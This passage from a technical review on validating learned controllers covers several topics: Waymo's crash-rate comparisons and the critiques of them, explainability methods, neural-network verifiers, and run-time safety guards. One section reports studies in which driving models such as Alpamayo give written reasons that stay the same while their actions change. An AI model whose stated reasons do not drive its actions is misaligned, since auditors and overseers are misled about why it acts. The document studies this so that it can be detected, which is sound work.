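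The human benchmark matters as much as the crash count. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers crash five times per million miles downtown and once in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 2 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

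Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo corrects the benchmark for reported injuries using a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

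A robotaxi company counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per million miles, not the number of crashes. The two differ because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo puts the national human figures for 2022 at 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses crashes, giving a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with the number of crashes.

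### Who has checked it

Waymo's own staff wrote the comparison. Journals have published its method after peer review, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, and Waymo applies the method to later data without a new review each time. The results for 220 million miles have not themselves been peer-reviewed, although Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes them that way. Waymo lets anyone download its mileage, the official report number of each crash and the data behind the benchmark.

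The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, deals with unreported human crashes in a different way. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until 2025 this included tiny scrapes. The researchers narrowed 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 down to 736 separate crashes that happened on public roads with the automation in use. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver.

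Over about 50 million miles, this gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The two methods make different assumptions about unreported crashes, so their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's assumptions about them don't explain the result. Both methods still rely on Waymo's mileage data, which is available only from Waymo.

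The estimates in the IIHS study are much less certain for the smaller categories. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent higher than the human one, but the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. They had one crash with a pedestrian. According to the summary, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but that interval also includes no difference. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, based on very few crashes.

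Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's liability claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that property damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

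### What the critics dispute

No one assigns trips at random to a Waymo car or a human driver, so the comparison lacks the main protection of the Toyota trial. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity centre, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and would like designed experiments that control for weather and road conditions. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible but said outsiders could already do it. The IIHS study has since partly met Liu's objection, though it isn't a controlled experiment either.

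Liu also objected that comparing Waymo with ordinary human driving is unfair because Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This is a strong objection to any comparison with the national average, but a weaker one to Waymo's benchmark, which excludes freeways and accounts for which areas its cars drive in. The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day. The results also don't extend to winters in Minneapolis, because none of the cities has much snow.

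About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, which means fewer people to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car. Of these, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, there would have been roughly 40 per cent more injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been about 75 per cent instead of 82. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show a similar reduction. Empty cars therefore account for some, but not most, of the reduction in injury crashes.

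Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo replied that the auditing company TÜV SÜD had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but this doesn't answer her point because the audit result gives no rate of intervention. The crash figures measure the cars and the remote staff together. Passengers care about that combined performance, but a validator can't tell from it how well the policy would do with less help.

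Waymo's human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. The company says it counts all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on present traffic, and that no public data would allow the same comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans nevertheless compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers. It found fewer injury crashes overall for Waymo, but a rate of serious or fatal crashes 1.5 times that of the ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single incident makes up a third of the case. If that means one crash out of three, removing it would lower the ratio to 1.0. Even with it included, three crashes would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

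Waymo's best result, a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes, is fragile in the same way because it is also based on three crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90 per cent. That would still be a large improvement, but the often-quoted "ten times safer" is less precise than it sounds.

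Critics also ask whether miles driven with old software count as evidence for the current version, and a crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as passing stopped school buses. Waymo regularly updates its comparison using ordinary 95 per cent intervals, and these repeated looks increase the chance of a false positive. This hardly matters for injuries, because the reductions are so large. But the first significant result for deaths may only narrowly reach significance, so Waymo should either decide in advance the mileage at which it will judge deaths or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks.

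### Why Tesla's figures can't be set beside Waymo's

Outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In January 2026 an IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's robotaxis, or on those of Amazon's Zoox, to draw any conclusions. At a Senate hearing the next month, described in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering promised that the company would take responsibility for software errors. Taking responsibility would help victims, but it wouldn't show how often the errors happen.

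Tesla publishes the average distance its customers travel between crashes while using its driver assistance system. That figure depends on the driver as well as the software, because the driver may prevent crashes the software would have caused, or may trust it too much and stop watching. A Waymo car has nobody in the driving seat, so neither effect applies.

Drivers also choose where to switch assistance on, which can distort comparisons of crash rates. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities. An assistance system that prevents no crashes, but does 80 per cent of its driving on motorways and the rest in cities, will have 1.6 crashes per million miles. That is lower than the 2 per million for a robotaxi that drives only in cities and halves the human rate there.

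Raw crash counts are no more helpful. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that most crash reports for driver assistance come from Tesla because its fleet is large, not because its risk per mile is higher. Distance between crashes can mislead too. Waymo cites an example in which one system travels 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both travel 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

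Researchers who lack mileage data can still compare the kinds of crash that different companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports automated driving crashes, and acknowledges that its method cannot measure crash rates. Waymo's figures show that a kind of crash can make up a larger share of the total while happening less often per mile. Rear-end collisions make up 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent for human drivers, but its cars have about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash, especially collisions at junctions, are much further below the human rates. To make rates comparable across companies, Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised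 operation.

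## Looking inside the policy: what explanation methods show

Explanation methods aim to show what causes a policy to fail, which engineers need to know to prevent further failures. A crash rate measures only how often the policy fails. A good explanation should help someone predict a failure or repair the policy afterwards, but an explanation can sound convincing without helping with either.

### Which inputs matter

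The simplest method is to change one input and see what the policy does. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, did this with a policy that sets the output of up to three compressors supplying compressed air to a tool factory. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds and each compressor's current level. On one representative day of factory data, the policy would have used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

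The team held the pressure at each of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, the policy's output rose with demand. With three compressors, it rose in steps as another machine switched on. An engineer can use these curves to predict the policy's action in a given condition and to see whether it keeps adding air above the system's 8 bar limit. The curves don't show what happens next, because in the factory the compressors' output changes the pressure.

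A policy with many inputs has too many combinations to sweep, so engineers often rank the inputs instead. *Gradient sensitivity* measures how much a tiny change in each input alters the action. For input j, averaged over N states, it is

G_j = (1/N) Σ |∂π(s)/∂s_j|

Gradient-based explanations can miss an input that determined the action. Under the engineer's rule for the simplified balloon, a balloon with 15 per cent charge stays at its height because the battery is low. Raising the charge to 15.1 per cent does not change the action, so the gradient for charge is zero.

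*SHAP* replaces inputs with values taken from other states and measures how the action changes. Suppose the compressors run at 50 per cent on average. With the present low pressure but typical values for the forecast, the policy would set them to 70 per cent. With the present high forecast but typical pressures, it would set them to 60, and with both present values it sets them to 90. Low pressure adds 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added after the forecast, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. The forecast adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values sum to the full rise of 40 points. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added.

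In the compressor study, both the SHAP and gradient rankings put pressure first, usually followed by the nearest forecast. They disagreed in the setup with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast and gradient ranked it below. Both rankings may be correct, because gradient measures the effect of changing an input slightly, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing its value. An engineer who asks which input matters more therefore has to specify how much it changes.

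SHAP can also combine values that never occur together, such as a balloon's full battery from the afternoon and the sun's position just before dawn. The policy's reaction to this impossible state then affects the explanation.

Bezold and colleagues repeated the SHAP analysis on a policy trained for only five rounds, and one compressor's level ranked first, above pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only when the policy is competent. But the barely trained network may have depended on that compressor, in which case the ranking correctly showed what a bad policy relied on. An engineer could test this by varying the compressor's level and checking whether the policy's output changes.

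A ranking of inputs that contradicts the physics is a good reason to investigate the policy, but one that agrees with the physics is only weak evidence that the policy is safe. A policy can respond sensibly to pressure nearly all the time and still do something dangerous in a rare state.

### Saliency maps and the tests they failed

For a policy that uses camera images, researchers often display the same kind of measurement in a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the image that most affect the output. A bright patch on a pedestrian looks like proof that the policy has detected the pedestrian.

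In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making saliency maps for image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the network had learned. The maps should have changed completely, but with some popular methods they hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, and would have produced a convincing outline of a pedestrian even for a network that had learned nothing. Plain gradient maps passed the test, which shows that they depend on the weights but not that people will interpret them correctly.

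In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested people's interpretations of saliency maps for policies that played Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score quickly. Observers had seen bright patches near tunnels on the maps and concluded that the policy was aiming for the tunnels. The researchers edited the game to move the tunnel sideways, and the bright patch did not reliably move with it. They recommended using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by experiment. The same caution applies to Loon's published analysis of how sensitive its network was to the wind.

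### When a policy learns the wrong cue

A policy trained by imitation can rely on something that merely accompanies the right action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this *causal confusion* in 2019. In their example, a dashboard lamp lights when the driver brakes, and a network trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the lamp is on.

Such a policy can look excellent on recorded driving. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The lamp lights one picture after braking starts and goes out one picture after it ends. A policy that brakes whenever the lamp is on is wrong in only two of every 600 pictures, so it agrees with the driver 99.7 per cent of the time. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the lamp comes on only after braking has started.

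An attribution method could expose this fault before a road test by showing that the lamp influences braking far more than the road ahead does. An engineer could confirm it by testing the policy on four edited pictures, one for each combination of lamp on or off and pedestrian present or absent. If the policy brakes whenever the lamp is lit and ignores the pedestrian, the engineer can retrain it with the dashboard covered.

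Most misleading cues are harder to remove. A car's speed is also correlated with braking, because a car that is slowing down usually continues to slow, but the policy needs its speed to drive. De Haan and colleagues found that more information made their imitators worse. They therefore trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then used trial runs or an expert's answers to find the subset that gave the right behaviour. Only such trials or answers could show which inputs to ignore.

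### Copying the policy into a decision tree

*Distillation* trains a simpler model to copy the policy. The copy is often a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that an engineer can read from top to bottom. These rules cover every state, whereas an attribution explains a single action.

Much of this work follows VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It uses DAgger, with the original network instead of a human expert correcting the copy, and gives more weight to costly mistakes. If the tree takes action b in state s, the cost is

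max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, b)

where Q is the network's estimate of future reward. Suppose a balloon's network values going up at 10.2 and staying at 10.1. A tree that stays loses 0.1. At dusk, with little charge, going up may be worth 9 and going down 3. A tree that goes down loses 6, so this mistake counts 60 times as much.

Most reports of a distilled tree give the percentage of decisions on which it agrees with the policy, but this figure can be very misleading. Suppose a balloon's controller makes a decision every three minutes, or 480 a day, and a tree agrees with it 98 per cent of the time. They differ about ten times a day. If those ten cases are spread over the day and the options were nearly equal, the tree is a good guide to the policy. But all ten could fall in the same half-hour at dusk, and the tree would then be wrong for the whole period in which the balloon chooses its height for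 the night.

A validator should therefore ask to see the disagreements themselves, starting with the most serious. VIPER's measure of seriousness is useful for ranking them, but it depends on estimates that the network learned in simulation, so an engineer who knows the system should also look for dangerous cases among those ranked as minor.

In a master's seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that balances a simulated pole on a cart. The network has 67,329 adjustable numbers. The tree applies at most seven tests before choosing a force, so it has at most 128 rules. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time and handles combinations poorly, so they gave this one an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular speed. They also disturbed the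 network's actions while recording them, so that the tree could learn how to recover from a near fall.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, and the network had also achieved the maximum score. The network applied a smooth, varying force, while the tree could choose only from a fixed set of forces and switched rapidly between pushing left and right. This switching could wear out the motor on a real cart. It is unclear how far the pole swung as a result, because the paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians either side but also says it stayed within the failure limit of 0.209 radians.

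An engineer who used this tree to predict wear on a motor driven by the network would get the wrong answer, even though both controllers had a perfect success rate. The tree is more useful as a replacement for the network. Its designers can read a bad rule and change it, and a small tree is much easier to check by formal proof. Once the tree is in control, it needs its own trials, and its agreement with the old network no longer matters. Trees are most readable when the inputs have names, as in the pendulum task, rather than being pixels from a camera.

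### Features inside driving and robot models

With camera images, researchers can look instead for meaningful quantities inside the network. Because of superposition, they often need a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to separate features that share the same units:

1. The researchers record the activity h of one layer of the policy over many scenes.
2. They train the autoencoder to describe h as a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and to rebuild the activity from that list. A typical training objective is to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|, where ĥ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions.
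3. They look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "vehicle stopped ahead".
4. They change the feature's strength, feed the altered activity back into the policy and see how the planned path changes.

The last step matters most, because a feature may accompany braking without contributing to it, as the dashboard lamp does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies this approach to a planner that uses one front-facing camera. The researchers edited images to check that features responded to the right objects, and found that changing individual features altered the planned path in predictable ways. The planner was also a realistic one to study, because its error on recordings of rare situations such as roadworks averaged 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 for three other planners.

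In 2025, Häon and colleagues used a related method on robot models. They found internal directions associated with ideas such as speed, and changed how a real robot arm moved by strengthening them, without retraining the model.

These experiments show that a policy can respond to a feature. To show that the feature caused a particular stop, an engineer would have to remove it in that scene and see whether the car still stopped. The autoencoder also copies the policy's activity imperfectly, and the cause of a failure may be in the part it leaves out.

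*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports better performance from an added component that used features, which is some evidence that features can help improve a policy. But an average score can improve without anyone finding and removing a specific fault, and being able to steer a planner does not mean being able to predict when it will fail.

### Driving models that state their reasons

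Some newer driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, give a written reason with the planned path. Alpamayo is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that combines images and language and produces actions. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) claims that Alpamayo's explanations enable "transparency and safety auditing". An auditor can use them this way only if the stated reason helped produce the path. Training can teach a model to write sensible reasons and plan sensible paths with little connection between the two.

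Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful. In their example, a car changes lanes and the model's stated reason is that a fallen tree blocks the original lane. If that reason is faithful, editing the tree out of the image should make the car stay in its lane. Similarly, replacing the model's written decision "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

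Researchers compared Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning had improved its paths. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, although sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning also improved. This suggests that the reasoning and the paths are loosely connected, but the comparison didn't test this directly because nobody altered the reasoning to see whether the path changed.

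*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result from a test of Alpamayo-R1. Small changes to the camera image altered the model's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, but its stated reasons stayed the same, so an auditor reading the log would have found the same explanation for a safe path and a crash.

In other models, language has some of the expected effect on the planned path. *GridDriver* (2026) reports that changing the language in its driving model affected the path, but that the model's reasoning was not yet consistent. This suggests that the language can influence the path without fully explaining it.

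Foutter and colleagues used training to strengthen the connection between a driving model's stated reasons and its actions. They trained a second model to check whether the driving model's description matches the scene, its justification follows from the description, and its manoeuvre and path follow from the justification. Rewarding the driving model for passing these checks made its faithfulness score 4 per cent higher than an existing method that matches reasons to actions did, and 18 per cent higher than training on path error alone did. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to artificially edited rare scenes. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a model could pass every check and still compute its path separately from the reasons it gives.

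*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a network on reasons taken from a rule-based planner, which records exactly which rule selected each path. These reasons correctly explain the planner's choices, but the network may learn to produce the reason and the path through different computations, so it needs the same tests as any other model.

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the reasoning outside the planner. A separate model lists facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the vehicle ahead. A written rule then removes any of the planner's 32 candidate paths that contradicts those facts, unless that would remove all of them. Whenever the rule changes the car's path, an engineer can identify which fact caused the change.

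On a set of difficult simulated and recorded scenes, the rule changed the path in 1,221 of about 5,900 frames. In just 40 per cent of these cases, the simulator confirmed that the rejected path would have failed for the stated reason, so a reason can be faithful and still be wrong. The fact-listing model also missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the rule can't be triggered by a fact that isn't listed.

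The planner's driving score rose from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts caused this gain, the team switched the planner to its next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The fact-based version scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the 95 per cent interval ran from -0.1 to 4.2 points. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and the whole interval was above zero. Accurate facts can therefore improve the score, but the experiment did not establish that the model's own facts improved it.

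The team also gave the facts to a learned component that chose between paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, so it was clearly using them. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference that chance could explain. Changing the stated reasons and getting a different path therefore shows that the policy uses those reasons, but not that they make it safer.

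### A display that helped people predict the car

The most direct evidence that an explanation can help someone anticipate failure comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which the robotaxi company Motional and MIT published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of a trained planner to convert its internal activity into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path, and a display shows them while the car drives.

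This makes the explanation faithful by construction, in the sense that the displayed concepts feed into the decision. The approach required 130 million labelled examples. Tomov, who is one of the researchers and works for Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the resulting planner's driving performance was within 1 per cent of leading algorithms.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. The team disproved this by removing the cone, after which the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, and Tomov reports that the display helped the researchers resolve the fault.

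In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner had not taken the cyclist into account. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking system had stopped the car. Because the car stopped each time, watching it from outside had led the safety driver to conclude that the planner was accounting for the cyclist. After seeing the display, the driver became more careful near cyclists.

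In a larger online study using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Measuring these predictions is closer to what a validator needs than asking whether people find an explanation clear or trust the car more. But the planner was an early experimental version with known gaps, so the display had more faults to reveal than it might in a finished product.

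CW-Net explains only the last part of the decision. It can show that the planner is reacting to a stopped vehicle, but not why the earlier layers detected one on an empty road. It also can't name a hazard outside its list of concepts. The number labelled "close to cyclist" may carry other information that the last layers have learned to use. Engineers should therefore still remove the cyclist from a scene and check that both the number and the path change as expected.

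### Whether a controller needs an explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. The balloon tree that fails at dusk illustrates the danger. Rudin also rejects the idea that understandable models must perform worse, especially when the inputs already have clear meanings.

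The balloon planner supports her argument, since it has a readable cost function and beat Loon's released network in simulation. The compressor policy also has named inputs, but Bezold and colleagues compared it only with the installed controller, so nobody knows whether a readable controller would have saved as much energy. Her argument is harder to apply to camera images, because a learned model has to process them before anyone can write a rule about cyclists.

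The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite for medicine, also in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible mechanism instead of a trial. The operator who blamed the traffic cone made the same kind of mistake. London would require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use, and would not reject it just because nobody can explain it.

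London's standard works well for outcomes that trials can measure, such as Loon's hours in range or Waymo's injury crashes, but less well for failures too rare to appear in a trial. For those failures, an explanation can provide evidence missing from a good crash record by revealing a specific fault, such as a planner that ignores cyclists.

Sanchi (*AI and Society*, 2026) ties explanation to liability and human oversight. Both concern individual events, so averages over many cases are little help. A court deciding who is responsible for a crash needs to know why that particular car failed to brake. An investigator may be able to answer much of that question by replaying the recorded inputs with the pedestrian moved or the lamp switched off. The model's own written reason would be weak evidence unless someone had already tested its faithfulness.

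A supervisor who has two seconds to take over needs to know in advance which situations the policy handles badly. The cyclist test shows how a driver can draw the wrong conclusion from a car that has always stopped. When a car relies on a human to catch its mistakes, a good average record is not enough if that person misunderstands what the car is reacting to.

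## Proving limits and enforcing them at run time

Even when nobody can explain how a policy works, engineers can try to prove that it never does certain things, or add a run-time guard that overrides it when it does. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones, but the requirement has to be stated mathematically. A run-time guard requires no knowledge of the network, but it has to measure the danger correctly and act in time.

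### Proof or counterexample

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range for each input and a property the output should have. It returns either a proof that the property holds for every input in those ranges or a counterexample, an input in those ranges for which the property fails. If the problem is too hard, the verifier runs out of time and returns neither.

Suppose a tiny network receives a car's sideways offset x, between −1 and 1 metre, and outputs the size of a steering correction:

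y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

An engineer wants proof that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding their limits shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 0. The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first is zero when x is negative, so y is at most 1 in both halves and the property holds for every possible offset. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

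Each term of this kind is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. To avoid splitting most hidden units into their two cases, their program let units break the on-or-off rule temporarily, repaired the violations one at a time, and split a unit only when repeated repairs had failed.

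The Reluplex team tested its verifier on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks had learned to reproduce a large lookup table. Each has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Reluplex proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. In another, it found an input where the advice disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

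One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly written requirement or a bad network, and someone who knows the system has to decide which.

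### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex needed nearly 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and timed out on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

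The competition covered networks of very different sizes. In this table, a tool settled a problem if it found a proof or a valid counterexample.

| What the network does | Adjustable numbers | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | A measure of instability falls at every step | 80 of 80 |
| Certifies the safety of simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within its limits | 12 of 12 |
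| Gives ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | The advice suits the encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The output stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 |
| Recognises objects in small images | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 178 of 200 |
| Recognises objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |

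Other problems asked whether an output always rises with a given input, or whether a predicted power flow stays within a grid's limits.

Each of the 18 proofs in the last row covers only small changes to one photograph, so they don't show that network size is unimportant. Some much smaller networks are harder to verify. On 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, with networks of at most 1.8 million parameters, the best tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool completed a proof.

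Camera images also make the requirement hard to write, because nobody can specify "every image that contains a pedestrian" as ranges of pixel brightness. A requirement such as "an intruder between 1,000 and 2,000 metres away" is already a range. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller, so that the inputs became the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within set ranges of those inputs, but a real camera may produce others.

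Current driving models are also much larger. NVIDIA plans to shrink its 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use in cars, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry conference. The smaller version would still have about 14 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the overall winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both answers. The judges penalised neither answer, probably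 because the counterexample worked only within the small rounding tolerance that the rules allow.

A validator should therefore ask for results from two independently written verifiers and for a safety margin much larger than any rounding error. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### From one output to the whole loop

The Reluplex proofs concern one piece of advice at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice, how the advised aircraft turns and what the intruder does. Katz and colleagues left this problem to future work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats the verification of control systems separately because their requirements concern the state of the physical system.

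*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. It found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice still collided with an intruder, even when the aircraft had perfect sensors and the intruder flew straight. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because advice can satisfy every property that engineers checked and still lead to a collision over a minute of flight.

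*Reachability analysis* checks the controller together with the system it controls. It starts with a set of possible states and, at each time step, calculates a set that contains every state that could follow. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for the period they cover.

The main difficulty is keeping the sets from growing too large. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre either side of its lane's centre, and at each step the policy removes half the offset. After ten steps, the car is within 1 millimetre of the centre. A crude program might record that the offset lies between −1 and 1 metres and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, but not which correction goes with which offset. Its set would extend to 1.5 metres either side after one step and to 58 metres after ten. The set still contains every position the car can reach, but it is too large to prove that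 the car stays on the road. Better programs track the connection between offset and correction, or split the set into smaller pieces.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a program called CLIPPER on a standard set of 12 problems. CLIPPER solved two of the largest, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with 6, which the strong competitor CORA left undecided. CLIPPER calculates in separate time steps, so it doesn't cover what happens between them. Twelve variables are also few for road traffic, where a car and three neighbours have 16 if each is described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading.

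Reachability normally covers a limited period. A *Lyapunov function* can cover unlimited time. It gives each state a number V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system approaches the target. For the car whose offset shrinks by a tenth per step, V could be the square of the offset, which falls by 19 per cent per step. If the policy also adds up to 1 cm of error per step, V is certain to fall only while the offset is above 10 cm. This shows that the car returns to within about 10 cm of the centre and stays there.

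For more complicated systems, engineers can train a second network to act as V. Training doesn't guarantee that V falls everywhere in the chosen region, so they then use a verifier to try to prove it. A related certificate defines a set of states that meet the safety limits and that the system can never leave.

Both kinds of certificate depend on a model of the physical system. In the competition's drone problem, even the drone's motion comes from a small network trained to approximate the equations. A proof about Xu and Tran's simplified pendulum model would not have applied to their real cart.

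### A simple controller behind a complex one

Most policies are too large to prove safe, so engineers often guard them at run time instead. The *simplex arrangement*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has a complex controller, a simpler backup that engineers can analyse, and a rule for switching between them. At each step, the rule checks whether the backup could still recover after the complex controller's next action. If not, the backup takes over.

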